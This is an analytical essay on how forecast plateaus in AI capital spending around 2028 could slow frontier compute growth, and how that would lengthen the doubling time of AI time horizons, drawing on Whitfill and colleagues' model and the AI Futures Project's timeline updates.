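Most analysts expect industry spending to rise substantially in 2027 and then level off. JPMorgan predicts that sometime in late 2027 or early 2028, the outlook for the next quarter's spending will be "basically flat", according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*. UBS also expects little growth in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. Capital Economics expects a decline, according to 文 (2026), in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*.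 The research firm TrendForce covers only 2027 but recently raised its growth forecast from 50 to 60 per cent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

| Forecaster | What it counts | 2027 | 2028 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | AI capex | nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | levels off | Bloomberg |
| TrendForce | capex of nine cloud companies | +60%, to over $1.5 trillion | | Telecompaper |
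| Goldman Sachs | AI capex of the largest cloud companies | +50%, to $1.2 trillion | | Bloomberg |
| UBS | AI capex | +40%, to $1.4 trillion | +7%, to $1.5 trillion | Asianet Newsable |
| Entext | AI capex of the largest cloud companies | about +25% | | Bloomberg |
| Morgan Stanley | capex of cloud companies | | +12% | 文 |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | | about −10% | 文 |

These forecasts are uncertain, since companies and analysts both raised their figures during 2026. Even if they are right, compute would keep growing after spending levels off, because companies would still buy new and better chips every year. The following calculation starts from the 20 million H100 equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, two thirds of them in that year. It assumes that sales grow 2.5x in 2026, that spending rises 50 per cent in 2027 and then stays flat, that performance per dollar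 keeps improving by 1.49x a year, and that companies retire no chips.

| Year | Added, in millions of H100 equivalents | Stock at end of year | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7x |
| 2027 | 75 | 128 | 2.4x |
| 2028 | 111 | 239 | 1.9x |
| 2029 | 165 | 404 | 1.7x |

A plateau in spending therefore slows growth in the world's compute from 3x a year in 2025 to 1.7x in 2029. Replacing the plateau with Capital Economics' 10 per cent decline lowers growth in 2028 only from 1.9x to 1.8x. Chip prices could make a larger difference. If performance per dollar did not improve in 2028, the world's compute would grow about 1.6x that year. Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise 81 per cent in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027*, but part of that rise buys no extra compute because Gartner attributes it to higher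 memory prices.

### Memory, power and money

Chip makers and data-centre builders may be unable to meet demand. Customers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that suppliers will make in 2027 and 2028, according to a Moody's analysis described in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Connecting to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, so several American projects are trying to generate their own power.

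Microsoft has already cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A delay like this moves growth into a later year. If a company instead cancels an order because it no longer needs the chips, the growth rate falls for longer, though both look the same in one quarter's capex.

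Financing is also becoming tighter. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). JPMorgan thinks debt markets are nearing their limits and that the industry will need $2.9 trillion in equity over five years. Data centres may also face stricter regulation after the American midterm elections, although Goldman Sachs considers the risk to AI investment limited, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*.

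Developers could also deliberately slow training for safety reasons. A temporary pause leaves the chips in place and construction under way, so it delays progress without necessarily lowering the growth rate afterwards. A lasting limit on training runs would slow growth in the compute they use, even while total compute kept growing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic would slow development only together with the rest of the industry. A coordinated slowdown belongs in a separate scenario because spending data would show little sign of it beforehand.

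### Three compute paths

The paths below show a leading developer's R&D compute, with its level at the end of 2026 set to 1. They assume a current growth rate of 4x a year, in line with the growth of OpenAI's total compute. Halving the growth rate means going from 4x to 2x a year.

| Path | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
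| Growth rate halves at the start of 2028 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Growth rate halves at the start of 2027 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Delaying the slowdown by a year doubles compute in 2030, while avoiding it altogether raises compute by a factor of eight or more. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon would grow half as fast on the two slower paths once the slowdown begins.

Continued growth would soon exceed the supply of chips. If OpenAI's compute quadruples in 2026, it will have the equivalent of nearly 7 million H100 chips at the end of the year. At that pace, it would have about 435 million by the end of 2029, more than the world stock in the calculation with level spending. So the first path can last through 2028 only if OpenAI takes a much larger share of world compute, and it can hardly last through 2029 unless spending keeps rising steeply. Evidence for this path would include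 2028 budgets far above those for 2027 and a surge in orders for chip-making equipment. That equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and factories need more time to install it, so orders placed in 2027 mostly affect chip supply in 2029.

A slowdown around 2028 has the most support. It fits the spending forecasts and the OpenAI projection that Whitfill and colleagues used, and it is close to the 2029 date implied by the lead-time calculation. On this path, chip sales keep growing at about 2.5x a year through most of 2027, and then growth slows towards 1.5x. The change should appear earlier in fundraising, because data-centre builders raise much of their money in advance. JPMorgan says that "funding in 2027 is really for 2028" and expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. Bond sales below that forecast would be a warning of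 a slowdown, as would further caution from companies such as Alibaba, which has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres.

An earlier slowdown would require companies to abandon expansion they have planned and largely financed. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of its compute for 2027 is already under contract. One large contract, with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion, allows either side to withdraw on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic withdrew without replacing the capacity, that would be strong evidence for the third path. UBS is watching for other signs, including slower revenue growth at AI developers and weaker use of cloud capacity, according to Asianet Newsable. The largest cloud companies usually give their first figures for the year's capex with their January results, so the first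 substantial test will come in early 2027.

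## Converting slower compute growth into slower capability growth

If R&D compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, a forecaster has to work out how much more slowly the time horizon will grow. Whitfill and colleagues derive a rule that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute. The rule holds only if algorithmic progress depends on compute, and the evidence for that is mixed.

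### The proportional rule

In the model, the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the 50 per cent horizon, C is training compute, and A is the gain from algorithmic progress, so AC is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a horizon.

The derivation works with growth rates. A growth rate g here means the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Compute that grows 4x a year has a growth rate of ln 4, or 1.39, and compute that doubles has half that, 0.69. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so

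g_Y = γ(g_A + g_C)

The *elasticity* of the horizon, γ, is the percentage change in the horizon when training compute changes by 1 per cent and algorithms are held fixed.

Algorithms improve through experiments. The model borrows its account of this process from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. λ measures how much faster research goes when E grows, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

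g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β

When experimental compute grows quickly, the top of the fraction rises faster than the bottom and algorithmic progress speeds up. A then grows faster, until the bottom rises as fast as the top and progress settles at a steady rate. At that point βg_A = λg_E, so

g_A = (λ/β)g_E

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, so both grow at the same rate as the total, g_R. Substituting into the equation for the horizon gives

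g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g_R = c × g_R

The constant c combines the three parameters. Halving g_R halves g_Y, and because a doubling time is inversely proportional to a growth rate,

new doubling time = 7 months × ln 4 / ln 2 = 14 months

The same formula converts any other slowdown, but the result depends on how fast compute grew while the horizon was doubling every seven months. The calculation above uses 4x a year. Whitfill and colleagues found that R&D compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate in OpenAI's data, which implies that compute grew about 3.3x a year.

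| Future growth of R&D compute | Doubling time if past growth was 4x a year | Doubling time if past growth was 3.3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 9 months | 8 months |
| 2.5x a year | 11 months | 9 months |
| 2x a year | 14 months | 12 months |
| 1.5x a year | 24 months | 21 months |

If compute stopped growing, the horizon would keep lengthening for a while as researchers found further improvements, but its growth rate would fall towards zero.

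The rule describes the steady state, and algorithmic progress takes time to reach a new one. In the model, the half-life of this adjustment is ln 2/(λg_E), which is only months at the recent pace of compute growth but lengthens when compute slows. If λ is 1 and experimental compute doubles every year, the half-life is one year. A forecast that switches from seven months to fourteen on the day compute slows is therefore somewhat too pessimistic at first.

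### A test on two model families

If c is constant, F must be a power law. For any fixed set of algorithms, the logarithm of the horizon should then rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope whichever algorithms a developer uses.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that the developer trained in much the same way. They estimated most of the horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

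The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all of them but allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. This slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation (a partial R² of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest model with too little data for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating the least compute that could have produced each model's training loss, the R² rose to 0.949.

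The adjusted slope gives an elasticity of about 0.45. With algorithms fixed, ten times more training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times more compute. They also use the elasticity to estimate how fast algorithms improve, by calculating the rate needed to explain the horizon growth that larger training runs do not account for. The estimate is 3.5x a year, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2x to 37x.

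This test covers only half of the theory. It compares models with the same algorithms, so it provides no evidence on whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. A theory in which algorithms improve at a rate independent of compute would pass the test equally well.

### The forecasts for OpenAI

To produce dates, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025. After 2030, they assumed compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 pace. They also assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising at its historical rate.

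On this path, the slowdown starting around 2028 delays the one-month horizon by four years at 50 per cent reliability (from 2029 to 2033) and by seven years at 80 per cent.

Harder milestones slip more because a larger part of the journey falls in the slow period. Suppose the growth rate halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that was due six months later now takes a year, a delay of six months. A milestone that was due three years later takes six years, a delay of three years. In general,

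delay = time from the slowdown to the original date × (old growth rate / new growth rate − 1)

The 80 per cent horizon needs a few more doublings than the 50 per cent one to reach the same target, and in this forecast most of them come after the slowdown.

OpenAI's projection delays the milestone by four years, though it was due at most two years after the slowdown. A delay that long requires the growth rate to fall to well under half its former level, so forecasters who expect growth only to halve should not adopt the 2033 date.

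The starting points are also out of date. The horizon data ended in 2025, before Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. Both changes bring the dates forward, but the proportional rule doesn't depend on either. Whitfill and colleagues have published a web tool that converts any compute path a user enters into a horizon path.

### Researchers, human and artificial

The basic model has no researchers in it, but Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which research effort combines experimental compute and labour:

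research effort = E^(1−α) × L^α

L is the number of researchers and α is labour's weight. If OpenAI's staff continues to grow 1.6x a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, giving a doubling time of nearly 13 months. If hiring slows along with compute growth, as it might when investors become more cautious, the horizon's growth slows by the full 50 per cent.

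The appendix sets α, the weight of labour, at 0.67, citing *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). But that post gives 0.67 as the weight of compute, which would make labour's weight 0.33. The mix-up hardly affects the result for human staff. With compute growing 3.7x a year beforehand, the slowdown is 43 per cent with one weighting and 47 per cent with the other.

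The weight on research labour matters far more if AI systems do the research. To keep the horizon growing at its old pace after compute growth halves, research labour would have to grow about 6x a year if its weight is 0.67, but nearly 50x a year if its weight is 0.33. Fast growth in the number and quality of AI systems doing research could plausibly provide 6x, but nearly 50x would be very hard to achieve.

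Both calculations assume that extra labour can always make up for missing compute, though with diminishing effect. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well one replaces the other, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the need to scale up experiments as frontier models grow, compute and labour became strong complements, so that more of one was of little use without more of the other. The data are not sufficient to determine which version is right, and the two give opposite answers about whether AI researchers could offset a shortage of chips.

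Software progress could still accelerate even if compute and research labour are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a common economic formula with mild complementarity. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold before compute prevented further gains. With a limit that high, a forecast based on the proportional rule could still underestimate capability growth.

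Whitfill and colleagues say their model is accurate only until a software-only singularity begins. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill, estimate how close AI research is to that point. They ask when AI progress could accelerate with no growth in compute or human labour.

In their calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort in turn, which requires about 15 per cent more research effort per point.

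The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider that estimate very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point. They add that the gain per point is probably rising, so the threshold could be close.

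The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x, counting better data as well as better algorithms. If research effort still triples each year, 10x progress a year lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent per point, which is below the 9 per cent estimate.

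Below the threshold, the feedback loop from AI assistance amplifies growth that comes from compute and human labour but cannot replace it. At 9 per cent against a threshold of 15, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6 per cent through better AI researchers, then 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. If compute and human labour grew half as fast and the strength of the loop stayed constant, the horizon would eventually grow half as fast too, though from a higher starting rate. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled therefore does not by itself refute the proportional rule. The rule would fail if the loop kept strengthening while compute slowed, because growth could then hold steady or rise.

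### Diminishing returns and shifting budgets

The slight flattening in the Llama and Qwen data could mean that each further increase in training compute yields a smaller capability gain. Whitfill and colleagues refitted the data with a curve whose slope can change. In the best fit, the elasticity falls as compute grows, and the R² rose to 0.972. In the resulting forecast, the slowdown in compute growth delays the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

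The difference is so large because diminishing returns raise the compute needed for every milestone, and the developer has to accumulate that extra compute during the slow period. The past trend doesn't rule out diminishing returns, because when Whitfill and colleagues allow the elasticity to fall, they also re-estimate how strongly compute drives algorithmic progress, so that the model still matches the horizons observed up to 2025.

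The evidence for diminishing returns is weak, however. It comes from the largest models in two families, and a curve with an extra parameter almost always fits better. The horizons of leading models have also grown faster since 2024, whereas a falling elasticity alone would have slowed their growth. The seven-year delay is best treated as an illustration of how sensitive long forecasts are to the shape of F.

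The proportional rule also assumes that training and experiments keep constant shares of compute. A developer that shifts compute from experiments to training could hide a slowdown for a year or two. In the earlier example, the company's final training run starts at 10 per cent of its compute and grows 5x a year while the total grows 2.5x. If λ/β is 0.95, the horizon grows about a third faster in the first year than the rule predicts. By the third year the company is running fewer experiments than the year before, and growth drops below the rule's prediction. If horizon growth holds up shortly after chip purchases slow, a forecaster should check whether the developer is shifting compute in this way.

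### The faster growth since 2024

The derivation starts from the observations that the horizon and R&D compute each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. This still looks reasonable for compute, but it fits badly with the horizon's faster growth since 2024.

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four multiplies the growth rate by 1.75. If c had stayed constant, R&D compute growth would have had to rise from 4x to about 11x a year, but no published compute series shows anything close to that. Epoch AI says capabilities improved in the year before its February 2026 post "without much training compute growth", and thinks better data is the most likely reason.

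A supporter of the proportional rule can reply that the build-up of reinforcement learning added a temporary term to the equation. If so, c has not changed, the underlying doubling time is still seven months, and halving compute growth would lengthen it to fourteen. But if developers have permanently become better at turning compute into capability, c has risen, and halving compute growth would turn a four-month doubling time into eight months. We can't tell from the rule which starting point is right, because it only converts a change in compute growth into a proportional change in horizon growth.

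Compute may now account for a smaller part of capability growth. Better training data and RL tasks take skilled labour as well as chips. If these inputs have become more important since 2024, a compute slowdown would reduce capability growth by less than half.

### Whether algorithmic progress needs more compute

Most of the disagreement over the rule concerns g_A, the rate of algorithmic progress. Continued algorithmic progress would offset part of a slowdown in compute. If growth in training compute falls from 4x to 2x a year but algorithms keep improving at 3.5x, effective compute grows 7x a year instead of 14x, and the doubling time rises from seven months to nine and a half rather than fourteen.

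| Algorithmic progress after compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year | Growth of effective compute | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate halves, to 1.9x | 3.7x a year | 14 months |
| Stays at 3.5x | 7x a year | 9.5 months |
| Speeds up to 7x | 14x a year | 7 months |

In the last row, faster algorithmic progress fully offsets the slowdown. This requires algorithms to improve at about 1.5 times their previous growth rate.

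Whitfill and colleagues connect algorithms to compute through experiments, but the two may also be connected because many innovations only help in large training runs. Earlier estimates mostly ignored this second connection. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the figure of about 3x a year that many later studies use, warned that its extrapolations neglected it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that the concept of effective compute has the same weakness. It adds that better methods may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier. This distinction matters because a forecast of the leading time horizon depends on the frontier.

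*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the most direct evidence, having trained small language models with old and new methods and compared how much compute each needed. It found that most changes made since 2017, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, gave modest gains that stayed the same as models grew. Together, the methods whose gains did not grow with scale reduced the compute needed by less than 10x.

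Switching from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved more compute at higher levels of performance. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at one level and 29 times less at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of a large 2023 training run puts the gain from the switch at about 350x. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data multiplies that by another 3.7x. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress since 2012 that could be reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

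The size of such gains also depends on the baseline. The paper gives the example of a series of ever larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The algorithmic gain of the series grows about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers. If recorded progress is mostly of this kind, it will slow in proportion to the slowdown in training compute growth, even if researchers have all the experimental compute they want.

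Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms of the same type add nothing until the developer trains a larger model. Capability then equals the square of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of capability.

There are good reasons not to go that far. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions concern runs of up to 10^23, a hundred thousand times larger. The experiments also leave out post-training and do not test better data, which may have produced much of the recent progress. Synthetic data and distillation can greatly reduce the training compute needed for a given capability, and Epoch thinks gains from data may depend less on scale.

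The time horizon series begins with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the largest gain in the study came before the trend that forecasters want to extend. The study shows that algorithmic progress can depend heavily on scale, but it gives little evidence of how much of the progress since 2019 depended on scale.

The past dependence on scale might also not continue under a lasting shortage. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that work better at a fixed size, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, and Cunningham and colleagues raise it as another explanation for the scale dependence. Such methods could still be hard to find. Epoch AI asks why nobody has found many of them already, and leans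 towards strong compute bottlenecks.

Algorithmic progress very likely depends on compute to some extent, because developers test ideas in experiments and some ideas work only at scale. The stronger claim that it slows in full proportion to compute growth rests mostly on assumption. If compute growth halves, a capability doubling time of about 9.5 to 14 months, up from seven, covers most of the disagreement. Diminishing returns could make the doubling time longer than this range, and strong AI-driven acceleration could make it shorter.

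### A sudden loss of compute

The proportional rule suits a gradual slowdown but gives odd results for a sudden one, such as a company losing nine tenths of its chips during a takeoff (a period of very rapid AI progress). If C falls tenfold in the equation Y = F(AC), the predicted horizon immediately falls by a factor of 2.8, although the company still has its best model. If C means all the training compute the company has ever used, the cut hardly changes C, but the equation then also applies every new algorithm to training runs that finished years ago.

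A more realistic version treats effective compute as a stock that training adds to:

dQ/dt = A × C

Q is the stock of effective compute, and C is now the amount of training compute used per year. A new algorithm makes future training more productive but does not improve past training. The stock grows at a rate of AC/Q, so a tenfold cut in C initially slows its growth tenfold. Growth then partly recovers as algorithms improve.

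How far it recovers depends on research. Compare a company that keeps its compute fixed with one that loses nine tenths of it and then stays at the lower level. If progress ends up N times slower at the second company, that company needs algorithms 10/N times as good to reach the same capability. Its research effort is smaller by a factor of 10^λ, and finding better algorithms is harder by a factor of (10/N)^β. So

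N = 10^λ × (10/N)^β, which gives N = 10^((λ+β)/(1+β))

If β is very large, better algorithms are almost impossible to find and progress is the full ten times slower. If β is close to zero, only the loss of experiments matters and N is 10^λ. With the λ/β ratio of 0.95 from the labour calculation and a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, progress is roughly five to seven times slower. These values of λ are illustrative, and the result assumes that the company cuts training, experiments and AI researchers in the same proportion.

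For a gradual slowdown, this version and the proportional rule agree in the long run but differ in timing. If growth in AC halves from its current rate, the doubling time of the horizon rises gradually from seven months towards fourteen, reaching ten and a half months after about half a year and just over twelve after a year. The company ends up with twice the effective compute that an immediate switch would give it, and a horizon about 37 per cent longer, which is worth around six months of progress at the slower rate.

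## Choosing the fallback rate and calculating dates

If the time horizon's growth slows in proportion to compute growth, halving compute growth lengthens a seven-month doubling time to fourteen months and a four-month one to eight. A forecaster therefore has to decide which rate the slowdown applies to, which depends on whether the faster growth since 2024 will last.

### Candidate rates and their conditions

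| What happens | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI research increasingly speeds itself up | under 4 months, and shortening | more than 3 |
| Nothing ends | 4 months | 3 |
| A one-off boost ends, compute keeps growing as before | 7 months | 1.7 |
| Compute's growth rate halves, the other recent drivers last | 8 months | 1.5 |
| The boost ends and compute's growth rate halves | 14 months | 0.9 |

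The seven-month and eight-month doubling times are nearly equal but apply to opposite situations. The horizon grows 3.3x a year at the seven-month rate and 2.8x at the eight-month rate, a difference far too small to detect with METR's tasks. If the reinforcement learning (RL) boost has ended while compute is still growing fast, the doubling time will lengthen again, to about fourteen months, when compute slows. If compute has already slowed, the eight-month rate includes that slowdown. A forecaster who sees the horizon doubling every seven or eight months in 2028 should check compute spending before extrapolating the trend.

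The true rate may well lie between these values. If the one-off boost caused half of the extra growth, the doubling time rises to five months when the boost ends, and to about ten months if compute growth also halves. If compute growth halves but algorithms keep improving at their old pace, a four-month doubling time rises to about five and a half months instead of eight.

The fastest candidate has no fixed doubling time, but METR's finding at Anthropic allows a rough estimate. Doubling the pace of a four-month trend cuts the doubling time to two months, and METR's range of 1.3x to 3x gives about three months to six weeks. METR measured the speed-up on a benchmark index at one company, so it may not apply to time horizons. A four-month estimate that includes models released after October 2025 also already reflects part of the speed-up.

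AI-assisted research could also raise the slower fallback rates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's report that AI use alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. If that multiplier still applied during a compute slowdown, which is uncertain, a fourteen-month doubling time would fall to about eight months.

### The compute growth behind the seven-month rate

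The seven-month doubling time is a long-run average that Kwa and colleagues fitted to models released between 2019 and early 2025, while R&D compute at OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year. Nobody has yet observed how fast the horizon grows through several years of slow compute growth, so falling back to seven months may not be cautious.

A forecaster who expects compute growth to halve but still uses a seven-month doubling time is assuming that faster algorithmic progress or AI research labour will make up the difference. Either could happen, but the forecaster should state this assumption and give evidence for it.

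One objection is that the horizon and compute may have grown over the same years without one driving the other, since any two quantities that grow steadily look proportional on a chart. The Llama and Qwen results partly answer this objection because they link the horizon to training compute with algorithms held fixed. That effect alone would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to nine and a half months if compute growth halved. The remaining disagreement is about how far above seven months the fallback doubling time should be.

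The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* raises the stronger objection that capabilities depend on compute less than people had believed, because horizons grew twice as fast in 2024 and 2025 without any faster growth in compute. Another method like RL could offset a slowdown in compute growth, but a forecaster can't count on one arriving just as the slowdown begins.

### The proposal to return to seven months

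The same post makes the best-known case for seven months as a fallback. It argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI systems will reach the top of METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without being generally capable, the fast pace will slow considerably in 2026 or 2027, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything, will arrive in the late 2020s.

The slowdown is the best guess in this forecast, but compute still grows fast until about 2030, so seven months is the appropriate rate until then. The forecast's median time to AGI is still three years, so it does not predict slow progress overall.

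According to the post, if the fast pace lasted through 2027, leading models would have horizons of about six months in early 2028, which would probably be enough to make research inside AI companies about twice as fast. Progress would then accelerate further. METR's finding of doubled progress at Anthropic came more than a year before that date, when the longest horizons METR could measure were still hours or days. The comparison is loose, because METR did not attribute the whole speed-up to AI and Anthropic's best models were unreleased. The finding still weakens the proposal, because the research speed-up that could cancel a slowdown has appeared much earlier than the author expected, although the limit on RL's share of training compute remains.

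### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models slower input growth and AI-assisted research together instead of choosing a single fallback rate. The first milestone it forecasts is an *automated coder*, an AI that could replace a leading AI developer's entire coding staff.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts with METR's time-horizon trend and a guess about the horizon an automated coder would need. It converts that horizon into a required amount of effective compute, then projects when developers will reach it. Slowing growth in compute, staff and data delays the projected date, while AI assistance brings it forward by speeding up research. The model is run many times with different parameter values to produce a range of dates.

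The model also has a parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", that allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier or harder than the one before. The group expects doublings to get easier, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and an ordinary exponential never reaches infinity. According to METR's post on the limits of its measure, changing this factor can move the predicted date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on its value.

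A simplified version shows why the factor matters so much. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes f times as long as the one before, then

wait for n doublings = D × (1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f)

Suppose leading models had an 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 and the first doubling takes four months. The targets below are one working year (2,000 hours) and three working years (6,000 hours).

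| Length of each doubling compared with the last | One-year horizon | Three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent shorter | May 2028 | July 2028 |
| The same | May 2029 | November 2029 |
| 10 per cent longer | January 2031 | May 2032 |

If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in August 2029. Making each doubling take 10 per cent longer instead delays the date of the three-year horizon by almost four years, though all three versions look similar over the first few doublings. The AI Futures model applies the factor to effective compute instead of calendar time, so slower compute growth makes every doubling take even longer.

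In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, preferred a superexponential trend, and his version of the model forecast the automated coder for 2029. With a pure exponential and his other parameters unchanged, the forecast was 2034. Using the recent four-month doubling time moved the exponential forecast to 2030. Kokotajlo then expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average as RL came to dominate training compute, the same reasoning as in the LessWrong post. But he thought it plausible, though not likely, that the faster growth since 2024 was the start of the upward bend predicted by theory.

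Kokotajlo soon shortened his forecast. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Eli Lifland, his co-author on the model, cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of Kokotajlo's change came from reducing the 80 per cent horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month rate.

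By August the group had come to see the time horizon as a weak basis for the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added forecasts based on AI company revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

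The simple uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in about May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030. The uplift forecast doesn't need a target horizon, but it depends on surveys in which people probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

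All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group set the main parameters in each method using its own judgement, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set its parameters.

The November update by Lifland and colleagues, written within a week of METR's report on Anthropic, changed the forecast much more. In August, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026 was below 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of the group's model. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as a system that a company would rather have on its own than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that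 AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 gave later dates, because most of the simulations that reached 1.7x by November had been growing faster than those two figures imply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One of these extended the recent growth in AI systems' *research taste*, their skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and assumed that automation would not speed up progress any further.

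This forecast relies heavily on a single estimate. It keeps only the simulations that match 1.7x, which treats the estimate as a fact. But METR's range for Anthropic's overall speed-up starts at 1.3x, and METR said only that "perhaps" 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI. The model gave the observed value less than a 4 per cent chance, and part of that mismatch may come from error in the estimate. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of why the model failed "highly preliminary" and warn that the post may contain modelling errors.

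If they are right, the fallback rate matters little for these milestones, because the milestones arrive before compute growth is likely to slow. The rate matters if the acceleration turns out smaller or fades.

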